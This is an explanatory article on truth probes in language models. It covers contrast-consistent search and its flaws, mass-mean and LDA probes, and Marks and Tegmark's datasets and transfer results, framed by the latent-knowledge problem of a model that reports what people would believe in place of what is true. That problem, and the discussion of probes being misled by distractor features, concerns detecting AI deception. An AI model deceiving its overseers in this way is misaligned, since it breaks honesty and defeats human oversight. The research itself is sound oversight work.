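# Supervised truth directions in language models and what they show about latent knowledge

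## The latent-knowledge picture and the search for truth without labels

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A model may write something false because it lacks the information. It may also hold the information in its internal computation and still write something false, for example because its training text repeats a common misconception or because the people who rated its answers preferred a wrong one. Latent knowledge usually means information about what is true that a model holds internally, whether or not its output reports it. "Knowledge" is shorthand here, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses it for the real-world information that a model's weights encode, leaving aside whether a model can know or believe anything in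 the ordinary sense.

Since 2022, researchers have looked for this information in the form of a truth direction, which is a direction in the space of a model's internal states along which true and false statements separate. They began with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains without labels. Much of the search later moved to using statements that people had already labelled true or false.

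### Activations, probes and AUROC

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a running sum, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. Experimenters usually take the activation of the last token, since by that point the model has processed the whole statement.

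A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations while the model stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its score is the activation's projection on one direction, written θ. If true statements score high and false ones low, θ is a truth direction for those statements. An ordinary probe needs examples labeled true or false to find this direction.

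Accuracy, the share of statements a probe classifies correctly, depends on the cut-off between "true" and "false". A common alternative is AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. If two true statements score 3 and 2, and two false ones score 2.5 and 1, three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means perfect separation with the sign reversed.

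### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the standard statement of the problem behind CCS. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes the camera's view so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond appears safe. But under some plans somebody tampers with the camera, and the video looks reassuring even though the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

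People can label the reporter's training examples only where they understand what happened. The hope is that a reporter that answers these easy cases correctly will also answer hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that fit the easy labels equally well. The direct translator translates the predictor's own representation of where the diamond is into human terms. The human simulator computes what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and outputs that. The two give the same answers on the easy cases because people are right about those. When the camera has been fooled, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the labels give the simulator a lower training loss than the translator, because only the simulator reproduces them.

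The same difficulty applies to a probe on a language model. If researchers train the probe on their own labels, it may learn to detect what people would call true rather than what is true. This makes no difference when people know the answer, as with whether cats are mammals, but it determines whether the probe is useful for questions that nobody can check.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to remove human labels from the procedure. They studied existing models empirically, whereas Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that holds in the worst case. Their method starts from the logical fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. A feature that represents truth must therefore flip between the two, and they argued that few other features in a language model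 are likely to do this consistently.

The method starts from yes-no questions. For each question, the experimenter writes a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in their answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the texts is true, but the data has no labels showing which. The experimenter runs the model on both texts and records the activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

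The two texts differ in truth, but also in whether they end in "Yes" or "No". The ending is easy to detect but doesn't help find truth. To remove its effect, Burns and colleagues average all the "Yes" activations and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" activations. Both groups are then centred on zero, so the ending no longer splits the data into two clusters.

A linear probe then turns each centred activation into a number between 0 and 1:

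p(x) = σ(θᵀφ̃(x) + b)

Here φ̃(x) is the centred activation, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write p⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" text and p⁻ for its output on the "No" text. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

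The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe can trivially satisfy this loss by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the confidence loss penalises the probe unless one of the two outputs is close to 0. The confidence loss alone could be trivially satisfied by outputting 0 for everything, which the consistency loss penalises.

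If a probe gives a pair p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is [0.9 − 0.8]² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25, so minimizing the total loss favors the first probe. CCS then averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes". Here the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, so CCS answers "Yes".

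The answer could equally be "No", because nothing in the losses fixes the sign. A reversed probe, with 0.1 for the "Yes" text and 0.8 for the "No" text, is just as consistent. Its total loss is even slightly lower, at 0.02, because the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues later corrected this by taking the minimum over p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives both probes a loss of 0.02. CCS thus sorts statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues sketched a way to settle this without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must also be false, and its group is the false one. In their evaluation, they simply used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised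 Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) still chooses the sign of its unsupervised probes by the better AUROC.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about a passage. They compared CCS with each model's own zero-shot answers, given without worked examples in the prompt. They calibrated these answers by shifting the cut-off until half fell on each side. As a ceiling, they trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the same activations with labels. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had seen most of the datasets in training.

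| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Labelled ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The four-point advantage over zero-shot answers was remarkable for a method that uses neither labels nor outputs, but it was uneven across models. T5 alone accounts for more than half of it, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than the model's answers. CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts averaged 3.2 points, against 6.1 for zero-shot answers. CCS still fell 12.5 points short of the labelled ceiling, three times its gain over zero-shot answers, so the activations held a good deal of linearly readable information that it missed.

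*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* also describes an attempt to mislead the models, which is more telling about latent knowledge. Burns et al. put a string of absurd questions and answers before each prompt (the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon; the square root of banana is 42), expecting the models to imitate the errors. Most models barely reacted, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model's answers got worse while its internal information stayed intact. The main reason for caution, which the paper itself gives, is that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may come from the strangeness of the prompt and have little to do with imitated falsehood. The paper also did not test models that actively lie,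 because no suitable set-up was available.

### Five claims

The picture behind CCS combines five claims, which can stand or fall separately.

1. *Models encode truth apart from what they say.* Besides the misleading prefix, Burns and colleagues offered a case in which the outputs were nearly uninformative. They ran DeBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words, on Amazon reviews with no word masked. A method based on its outputs reached 71.6%, and CCS reached 93.7%.
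2. *The encoding is linear.* A single direction is enough to read it. The authors state this as a condition of the method: CCS can work only where a labelled probe on the same activations would also work.
3. *One encoding serves many contexts.* A CCS probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% when they transferred it across the datasets, slightly above the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They did, however, centre the activations separately for each dataset.
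4. *Consistency singles it out without labels.* Truth obeys the logic of negation, few other features do, and so a search for consistency ends at truth.
5. *It can be read where people cannot check the answer.* This is what would make the method useful against the human simulator. The 2022 experiments could not test it directly, because all ten datasets came with answers that people had supplied.

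### Why consistency was not enough

Only claim 4 sets CCS apart from ordinary probing, and the 2022 results already gave some reason to doubt it. Burns and colleagues also tried a cruder method, principal component analysis (PCA). They took the difference between the two centred activations of each pair and used the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. PCA has no consistency loss, yet it averaged 70.1%, about one point below CCS.

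Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, help to explain why CCS and PCA give such similar results. The condition for CCS to output "Yes" simplifies to θᵀ(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) > 0, because the sigmoid and the constant b drop out. It therefore depends only on the difference within a pair, which is also the quantity PCA works on. Several other loss functions did about as well as CCS in their tests, and they concluded that the method's success depends more on the paired data than on any particular loss. Directions drawn at random averaged 63.9% accuracy, against 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for labelled probes, so a CCS score in the low seventies should be compared with this random baseline rather than with 50%.

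They also advise against reading the outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, the outputs from UnifiedQA's encoder looked far more confident than those from its decoder, but the encoder's accuracy was 52.3% and the decoder's was 97.8%. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still says the probe's output can be read as the model's internal estimate of a proposition's truth.

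Farquhar and colleagues, a group at Google, challenged the basis of the claim with two short proofs. For any yes-no property h of the questions, however irrelevant, a probe can be defined by p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. For example, h could be 1 if the question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible total loss, although its answers depend only on whether the number of letters is even.

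Their other proof begins with a probe that someone has already trained and an arbitrary way of classifying the questions. Wherever the probe's answer disagrees with the desired classification, replace p⁺ by 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁻. In the worked pair this turns 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8, and the corrected loss stays at 0.02. Every CCS probe therefore has a counterpart with exactly the same loss for any classification whatever. (Fabien Roger had earlier in 2023 constructed several different probes with low loss and high accuracy.)

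The proofs show that certain functions exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them, as the authors state explicitly. A model may well have no direction in its activations that tracks the number of letters in the required way. Even so, the proofs show that, in principle, a low CCS loss is no evidence that a probe tracks truth. When CCS does find truth, the reason must lie in what is prominent in the activations, which depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

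Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to find out what is prominent in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and two versions of T5. They trained 50 probes per setting from different random starting points. In the simplest experiment, they appended the word "Banana" to the prompts for a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, then trained the unsupervised methods as usual. On Chinchilla, accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance. PCA and a clustering method separated "Banana" from "Shed" almost perfectly, and a substantial share of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

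That result seems puzzling because both texts in a pair contain the same random word, so its effect should cancel out. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why it may not. Suppose that swapping "positive" for "negative" moves the activation by a different amount in "Banana" prompts than in "Shed" prompts. Subtracting the means over the whole dataset removes only the average of the two movements. This leaves half their difference, with opposite signs for "Banana" and "Shed" prompts. This remainder flips within each pair, as the consistency loss requires, and it identifies the random word. The paper proposes clustering the prompts first and subtracting the means within each cluster. On Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS in the random-word test from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a labelled probe.

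Farquhar and colleagues next tried a less artificial distraction than random words. They told the model that a character called Alice was an expert on film reviews, and inserted her verdict, positive or negative at random. The unsupervised probes then predicted Alice's verdict instead of whether the review was positive. With the instruction-tuned version of T5 (trained further to follow instructions), a single mention of her view did not have this effect, but repeating it several times did. In a subtler variant, Alice gave no opinion on the test item, but worked examples in the prompt showed her refusing, as an anti-capitalist, to label any text as being about a company. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted the label Alice would give, though PCA and clustering mostly predicted the correct topic.

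These opinion experiments bear most directly on the human simulator, because they seem to show a probe detecting the belief of someone other than the model, but they are also less secure than the rest of the case. The authors point out that a probe could score well on Alice's explicit verdict just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice. Laurito and colleagues repeated the tests on newer models and found weaker effects for the explicit opinion. They reproduced the random-word effect, but could not reproduce the anti-capitalist result on any of three models.

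An ablation shows that the logical consistency requirement contributes little to CCS's accuracy. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b with one loss or the other removed, on five datasets where the full method reached 87% to 100%. Accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with the confidence loss alone, but fell to between 60% and 70% with the consistency loss alone. They explain that a direction along which the activations hardly vary gives outputs near 0.5 for everything, and such outputs are trivially consistent. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions of high variance. In a carefully made set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of those directions, and CCS then does very well, with about 99% accuracy on statements about the locations of cities. Accuracy was only 54% on a dataset of textual entailment (does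 one sentence follow from another?), and on several other datasets the result depended on the random starting point. They propose optimising consistency relative to the variance along a direction, which removes the dependence on the starting point but does not by itself identify which of several consistent features is truth.

By 2026 the objection extended to several methods besides CCS. Canavan and colleagues tested prompting methods, PCA, CCS and probes trained on an easy labelled task against data with a strong competing feature. One dataset consists of political statements with two unrelated labels, factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about correctness, most methods on Llama 3.1 8B still sorted the statements by leaning. Performance also fell when nearly all the training examples had the same answer, as would happen in a search for rare malicious code. No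 technique they tried was reliable across these conditions.

These studies used a probe trained on labels as a ceiling for the unsupervised methods, and it did well throughout. Logistic regression performed well in every experiment that Farquhar and colleagues ran, although they measured it on its own training data. In one experiment, topic classification with T5, it solved the task while every unsupervised method was at chance, so the information was present in linear form but not prominent enough to find without labels. Laurito and colleagues varied the prompt on a set of deliberately tricky claims. Telling the model to take each claim literally, or to answer as a careful professor, raised PCA from 66% to 79%. The labelled probe reached 81% with either instruction and with the original prompt.

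Labels were the obvious next step for testing claims 1 to 3. With labels, researchers can stipulate which feature the probe should look for, and labels for undisputed facts, such as the location of a city, are in principle freely available. Early labelled probes failed on sentences containing "not", but researchers could study that failure with more labelled data. Labels are harder to use for claim 5 because people still supply them. Farquhar and colleagues noted that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as distinct from what people think it knows. They judged it unclear whether this problem is harder than the one facing unsupervised methods.

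## The mass-mean probe and the evidence for a truth direction

With labels, it is easy to find a direction that separates one set of true statements from one set of false ones. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and in a space that large a plane can almost always split a few hundred points into two groups, whatever their labels. Separating one dataset therefore doesn't show that a model has a general truth direction. That claim requires the same direction to work for other topics and sentence forms. Researchers test this by measuring transfer, a probe's performance on data outside its training set.

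The standard evidence comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studied three sizes of LLaMA-2, a family of language models Meta released in 2023. It also introduced the mass-mean probe, which needs labels but no training loop. The probe's direction can differ from an ordinary classifier's even if the model represents truth along a single line, and this affects what a "truth direction" means in every later result.

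### From labels to a direction

The usual labelled method is logistic regression. Each statement has a label y, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. For a statement with activation x, the method models the probability of truth as

p(x) = σ(θᵀx + b)

and chooses θ and b to minimise the average over all statements of

−[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))]

For a true statement, this loss is about 0.05 if the probe outputs 0.95, and about 3 if it outputs 0.05. Statements on the wrong side of the boundary, or close to it, therefore have the most influence on θ.

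The mass-mean probe only needs two averages. Write μ⁺ for the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ for the mean activation of the false ones. The direction and the probe are

θ_mm = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p_mm(x) = σ(θ_mmᵀx)

Marks and Tegmark first centre each dataset by subtracting its overall mean, so the boundary passes through the origin and the probe classifies a statement as true if θ_mmᵀx is above zero. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Kenneth Li and colleagues had already used this direction earlier in 2023, under the name "mass mean shift", to push a model's activations towards truthful answers. Marks and Tegmark turned it into a classifier.

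The mass-mean formula finds the difference between the mean activations for any two groups of text, not only true and false statements. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies it to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and calls the result a grammaticality direction. The meaning of the direction therefore depends on how the experimenter chose the groups.

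Mass-mean probing ignores how widely the activations spread within each group. Marks and Tegmark therefore define a second version for test statements that come from the same distribution as the training statements. Subtract μ⁺ from every true activation and μ⁻ from every false one, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of what remains. This matrix records how much statements with the same label vary along each coordinate, and how the coordinates vary together. The corrected direction is

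θ_iid = Σ⁻¹θ_mm

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the components of θ_mm in directions where statements with the same label vary a lot, and enlarges those in directions where they vary little. This method is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936.

LDA and logistic regression look unrelated, but they give the same direction if the two classes have the same covariance. Suppose that true activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ⁺ and covariance Σ, that false ones follow a Gaussian with mean μ⁻ and the same Σ, and that both classes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a statement is true are

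log [P(true | x) / P(false | x)] = −½(x − μ⁺)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁺) + ½(x − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ⁻)

When multiplied out, the first product contributes −½xᵀΣ⁻¹x and the second +½xᵀΣ⁻¹x. These cancel because both classes share one Σ, which leaves

(μ⁺ − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

The log odds are thus linear in x, with weights Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻). Logistic regression also models the log odds as a linear function, θᵀx + b, so with enough data it converges to the same weights up to scale. Marks and Tegmark prove this for two Gaussians placed symmetrically around the origin. If the two covariances differ, the quadratic terms do not cancel, so the ideal boundary is curved and the two methods can give different linear approximations to it.

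There is also a practical obstacle. Researchers usually have fewer statements than an activation has dimensions, and in that case the estimated Σ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, deal with this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix I:

θ_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹θ_mm

When λ is very large, it outweighs Σ and the result is the mass-mean direction. As λ shrinks, the covariance correction has more effect. Varying λ therefore gives a continuous range of probes between the mass-mean probe and the corrected probe.

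### A worked example

Marks and Tegmark use a drawing of hypothetical data to explain why the two ends can differ. Four points in a plane illustrate the same thing. Let truth be the direction t = (1, 0), so that a true statement contributes +t to the activation and a false one −t. Let f = (1, 2) be a nuisance feature that contributes +f or −f equally often whether or not the statement is true, so it is independent of truth but not perpendicular to t. The four possible activations are ±t ± f.

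| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, +f | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| True, −f | (0, −2) | 0 | 2 |
| False, +f | (0, 2) | 0 | −2 |
| False, −f | (−2, −2) | −2 | −2 |

Real activations contain nuisance features of this kind. In the interactive charts accompanying their paper, Marks and Tegmark note that LLaMA-13B's activations for statements such as "Fifty-eight is larger than sixty-one" vary along two visible axes. One separates true statements from false ones, and the other seems to track the size of the difference between the two numbers.

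The mean of the true points is (1, 0) and the mean of the false points is (−1, 0), so the difference between them is (2, 0), which has the same direction as t. The nuisance drops out because +f and −f cancel in each average. The mass-mean probe recovers the truth feature exactly, but it is a poor classifier because the true statement at (0, −2) and the false one at (0, 2) both score 0. If a tie counts as half a success, the AUROC is 0.875.

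To find the corrected direction, we first subtract each class's mean from its points. This leaves only ±(1, 2), so Σ has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Σ has no inverse because its determinant is 1·4 − 2·2 = 0. If we add λ to both diagonal entries, the formula gives a direction proportional to (4 + λ, −2). As λ goes to zero, this tends to (4, −2), which we can rescale to (2, −1). This direction is perpendicular to f, because 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, so the nuisance no longer affects the score. Both true points score 2 and both false points score −2.

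On data that a plane can separate, logistic regression converges to the direction with the widest margin between the classes, which here is also (2, −1).

The perfect classifier is not the truth feature, however. In terms of the two features,

(2, −1) = 2.5t − 0.5f

Adding this vector to an activation moves it 2.5 units towards "true" and also shifts the nuisance by half a unit. The classifier needs the −0.5f term to cancel the interference from f. The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the feature's own direction, even when the feature is perfectly linear and unrelated to the nuisance.

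Published definitions do not always make this distinction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines the truth direction as the normal vector of the plane that separates true from false, which in the example is (2, −1), not t. It also groups the mass-mean probe with the linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that maximises the margin, and separately from logistic regression. The example suggests a different grouping, because the SVM and logistic regression both return (2, −1) and only the mass-mean probe returns t.

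Sadeghi and Becker show that multiplying the corrected direction by the covariance matrix of all the activations, true and false together, converts it back into the mean difference. In the example, this matrix has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 4), and multiplying it by (2, −1) gives (2, 0). Neuroscientists use the same conversion on classifiers of brain recordings because, as *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains, such classifiers often put weight on sources that carry no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise.

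### Which direction to prefer

In the example, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.89 (1 would mean identical directions). *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports similar values for honesty, which is related to the truth of a statement but distinct from it. The cosine between the logistic-regression direction and the mean difference, averaged over layers, was 0.94 in a Llama model and 0.80 in a Qwen model.

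Sadeghi and Becker found a much wider gap in three newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a set of restaurant and shop reviews labelled by sentiment. Directions near the classifier end of the family had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. On held-out examples from the same datasets, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. The mass-mean probe can therefore be much less accurate than the best classifier on varied text.

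There is still reason to use the simple mean difference, because LDA's correction is fitted to the nuisance features of one dataset, which may be absent or different in the next. For example, there is no particular reason to expect a correction that cancels variation among city names to help with Spanish vocabulary. *How well do truth probes generalise*, a replication study on the forum LessWrong, found that LDA improved accuracy within a dataset but transferred less well than the simple mean difference. Samuel Marks reported the same pattern in a comment on the study.

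The research group EleutherAI offers another argument, which covers cases where the labels only approximate the concept that the model uses. Suppose the model computes a value for its concept from an activation by an unknown linear rule with weights β, and that this rule predicts the labels better than a constant guess. EleutherAI proves that βᵀθ_mm must then be positive. Moving an activation along the mean difference θ_mm therefore increases this value whatever β is, and no other direction has this guarantee.

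For instance, the weights β = (1, 3) rank three of the four true–false pairs in the example correctly. A push along (1, 0) raises this rule's output by 1, but a push along (2, −1) changes it by 2 − 3 = −1, which has the wrong sign. The theorem covers only the sign of the effect and assumes the model reads the concept linearly. It gives no reason to expect good classification.

Taking the mean difference removes a feature only if it is balanced across true and false statements, as f was in the example. If three quarters of the true statements carried +f and three quarters of the false ones carried −f, the difference of the means would be 2t + f = (3, 2), which mixes truth with nuisance. Much of the work in *The Geometry of Truth* therefore went into the datasets.

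### The datasets and their scope

Marks and Tegmark wanted statements that the models almost certainly understood, so that a probe's failure would not simply reflect a model's ignorance. Each of their curated datasets covers one topic with one sentence template, but the datasets differ a lot from each other. As a harder test, they added three datasets from earlier work with more varied statements. They also added one dataset of text that makes no factual claims.

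| Dataset | Example or content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The same template with "is not in" | 1,496 |
| Spanish–English | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | 354 |
| Negated Spanish–English | The same template with "does not mean" | 354 |
| Larger than | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) | 1,980 |
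| Smaller than | The same numbers with "smaller" | 1,980 |
| City conjunctions | Two city statements joined by "and" | 1,500 |
| City disjunctions | Two city statements joined by "or" | 1,500 |
| Companies | "ArcelorMittal has headquarters in Luxembourg." (true) | 1,200 |
| Common claims | "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable." (labelled true) | 4,450 |
| CounterFact | "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish." (true) | 31,960 |
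| Likely | Nonfactual text with a likely or unlikely last token | 10,000 |

They took some care to remove shortcuts. For each city they wrote one true and one false statement, and they drew the false country in proportion to how often it appears in the true statements. Otherwise "China", the right answer for many large cities, would have been a sign that a statement was true. In the conjunctions, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole is true half the time. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translations by hand and deleted ambiguous words.

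Marks and Tegmark deliberately limit "truth" to the factual correctness of simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial declarative sentences. They exclude the correctness of answers to questions, which Burns and colleagues had partly tested with CCS. They also exclude insincere opinions, as well as false statements that a model makes because somebody told it to answer incorrectly. They say they did not try to separate truth from what people widely believe.

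### Locating the information by patching

A probe needs only one of the many activations that a statement produces. To choose it, Marks and Tegmark used patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and observing how the output changes. Their first prompt contained two city statements, each followed by the verdict TRUE or FALSE, and then the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", for which the model had to supply the verdict. The second prompt differed only in having "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true.

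They ran the model on the Toronto prompt and stored all its activations. Then they ran it on the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing a single activation with its stored counterpart and letting the rest of the computation continue. After each replacement they recorded how far the model's preference had moved from FALSE towards TRUE.

In LLaMA-2-13B, three groups of activations had a strong effect. One is over the city name and probably represents the city. Another is at the end of the prompt and already encodes the model's answer, since passing it directly to the model's output stage yields words such as "true". The third is between them, over the last token of the statement and the full stop that follows. Both prompts have the same text at these positions, so any difference in the activations there must come from the model combining the city name with the rest of the sentence.

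Marks and Tegmark hypothesised that this middle group stores whether the statement is true. Patching alone cannot confirm that, because a signal for "this city and this country belong together" would have the same effect. But patching did give them a principled reason to probe the activation of the full stop at the last layer where the group appears (layer 15 in LLaMA-2-13B). The 7B model also summarises statements at the full stop. LLaMA-2-70B does so for cities but not for Spanish translations, so there is less evidence for probing this token in the largest model.

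### What the activations look like

Before training any probe, Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations along their first two principal components, the directions of greatest variation. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements in the curated datasets formed visibly separate clusters, so truth was one of the most prominent features in these activations. Schouten and Bloem later found that CCS succeeds under this condition.

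In the more varied datasets, the leading principal components captured differences other than whether a statement was true. Charts from Marks and Tegmark show that, for statements about companies, these components mostly distinguish the three sentence templates in the data. But the first component of the cities data also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including varied ones.

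The plots also changed with model size. When Marks and Tegmark combined the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the 7B model's activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 13B model, each dataset separated into true and false, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, both separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark take this as a sign that larger models represent more abstract properties. They expect mid-sized models to represent narrower ones, such as "close association", which links "Beijing" with "China". The evidence for this trend comes from three models in one family.

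### Transfer between datasets

Separate clusters in each dataset do not establish a common truth feature. The 2023 version of the paper gives three possible explanations for the clusters. A model might have no truth direction, only features that each happen to match truth in one dataset, such as which cities belong to which countries or which words translate each other. It might instead represent the truth of comparisons and the truth of negated sentences as separate features. Marks and Tegmark favoured the third explanation, that the model has a general truth feature mixed with others whose relation to truth changes between datasets.

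Transfer can help to distinguish these possibilities. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on cities alone, on cities with their negations, on "larger than" alone, and on both kinds of comparison, and tested each probe on all the datasets. The strongest evidence against the first possibility comes from the older LLaMA-13B, where probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified the Spanish–English statements with more than 92% accuracy, regardless of the training method. The two datasets share neither a topic nor a vocabulary, so it is hard to name a feature other than truth, or something close to it, that would work for both.

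Adding opposites to the training data improved transfer overall. A probe trained only on cities can rely on any feature that correlates with truth in that dataset. Adding negated cities prevents it from relying on features whose correlation with truth reverses when "not" appears. But in his comments on the LessWrong replication, Marks noted that in LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated statements usually made transfer to ordinary statements slightly worse. For example, cities alone gave a better probe for Spanish translations than cities with their negations. He also saw better transfer among datasets that require factual recall than between those datasets and the number comparisons, and the disjunctions never transferred well.

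Transfer improved from the 7B to the 13B to the 70B model, in line with the plots. The version of the paper published in 2024 therefore limits its conclusion to models "at sufficient scale". This restriction was reasonable for LLaMA-2, but it does not set a minimum parameter count, since later models of a given size are generally more capable.

### Labelled probes against CCS

Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression, the mass-mean probe and CCS on the same data. For CCS, they formed contrast pairs by matching each city statement with its negation and each "larger than" statement with its "smaller than" counterpart. All three methods transferred well. In 2023 they reported that the mass-mean probe had a slight advantage on average. A year later they claimed only that it transfers as well as the others, but that adding its direction to the activations has more effect on the model's true-or-false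 outputs than adding theirs.

Labels brought little advantage over CCS for classification in these datasets, whereas CCS had trailed labelled probes by much more in the original 2022 experiments. Differences in the data explain much of this change. Burns and colleagues used long and varied prompts, but each curated dataset here has one template and little variation apart from truth, so an unsupervised method has few other prominent features to find. The pairing also relies on human knowledge, because somebody has to know that two statements have opposite truth values to pair them. The comparison does not include competing features like those Farquhar and colleagues introduced.

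Marks and Tegmark also compared the probes with the model's own answers. They showed LLaMA-13B several labelled examples in the prompt, asked whether each further statement was true, and calibrated the answers as Burns and colleagues had done. They concluded from the comparison that features other than truth also influence the model's output. This fits the claim that a model's activations can hold information that is missing from its answers, although the answers depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt.

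### Truth and probable text

Language models learn to predict text, so a probe might detect how probable a statement is instead of whether it is true. For ordinary statements, probability and truth nearly coincide. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation r between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it.

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with text probability |
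|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish–English | 0.95 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 |
| Negated Spanish–English | −0.89 |

The sign reverses because the model usually continues a negated sentence with the associated word. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. A probe that had learned from the city statements to detect probability instead of truth would therefore tend to label true negated statements false and false ones true. Marks reported that probes on the 70B model often transferred well to the negated datasets, which is strong evidence that they detect something other than probability. The argument is weaker for LLaMA-13B, because its probes trained only on cities did poorly on negated cities, as a probability detector would.

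The "likely" dataset provides a second control. Marks and Tegmark let LLaMA-13B write free text of up to 100 tokens, then chose either the most probable or the 100th most probable final token. They trained probes to distinguish the two kinds of ending and tested them on the true and false statements. If truth probes detected only probability, these probes should have done about as well as the truth probes.

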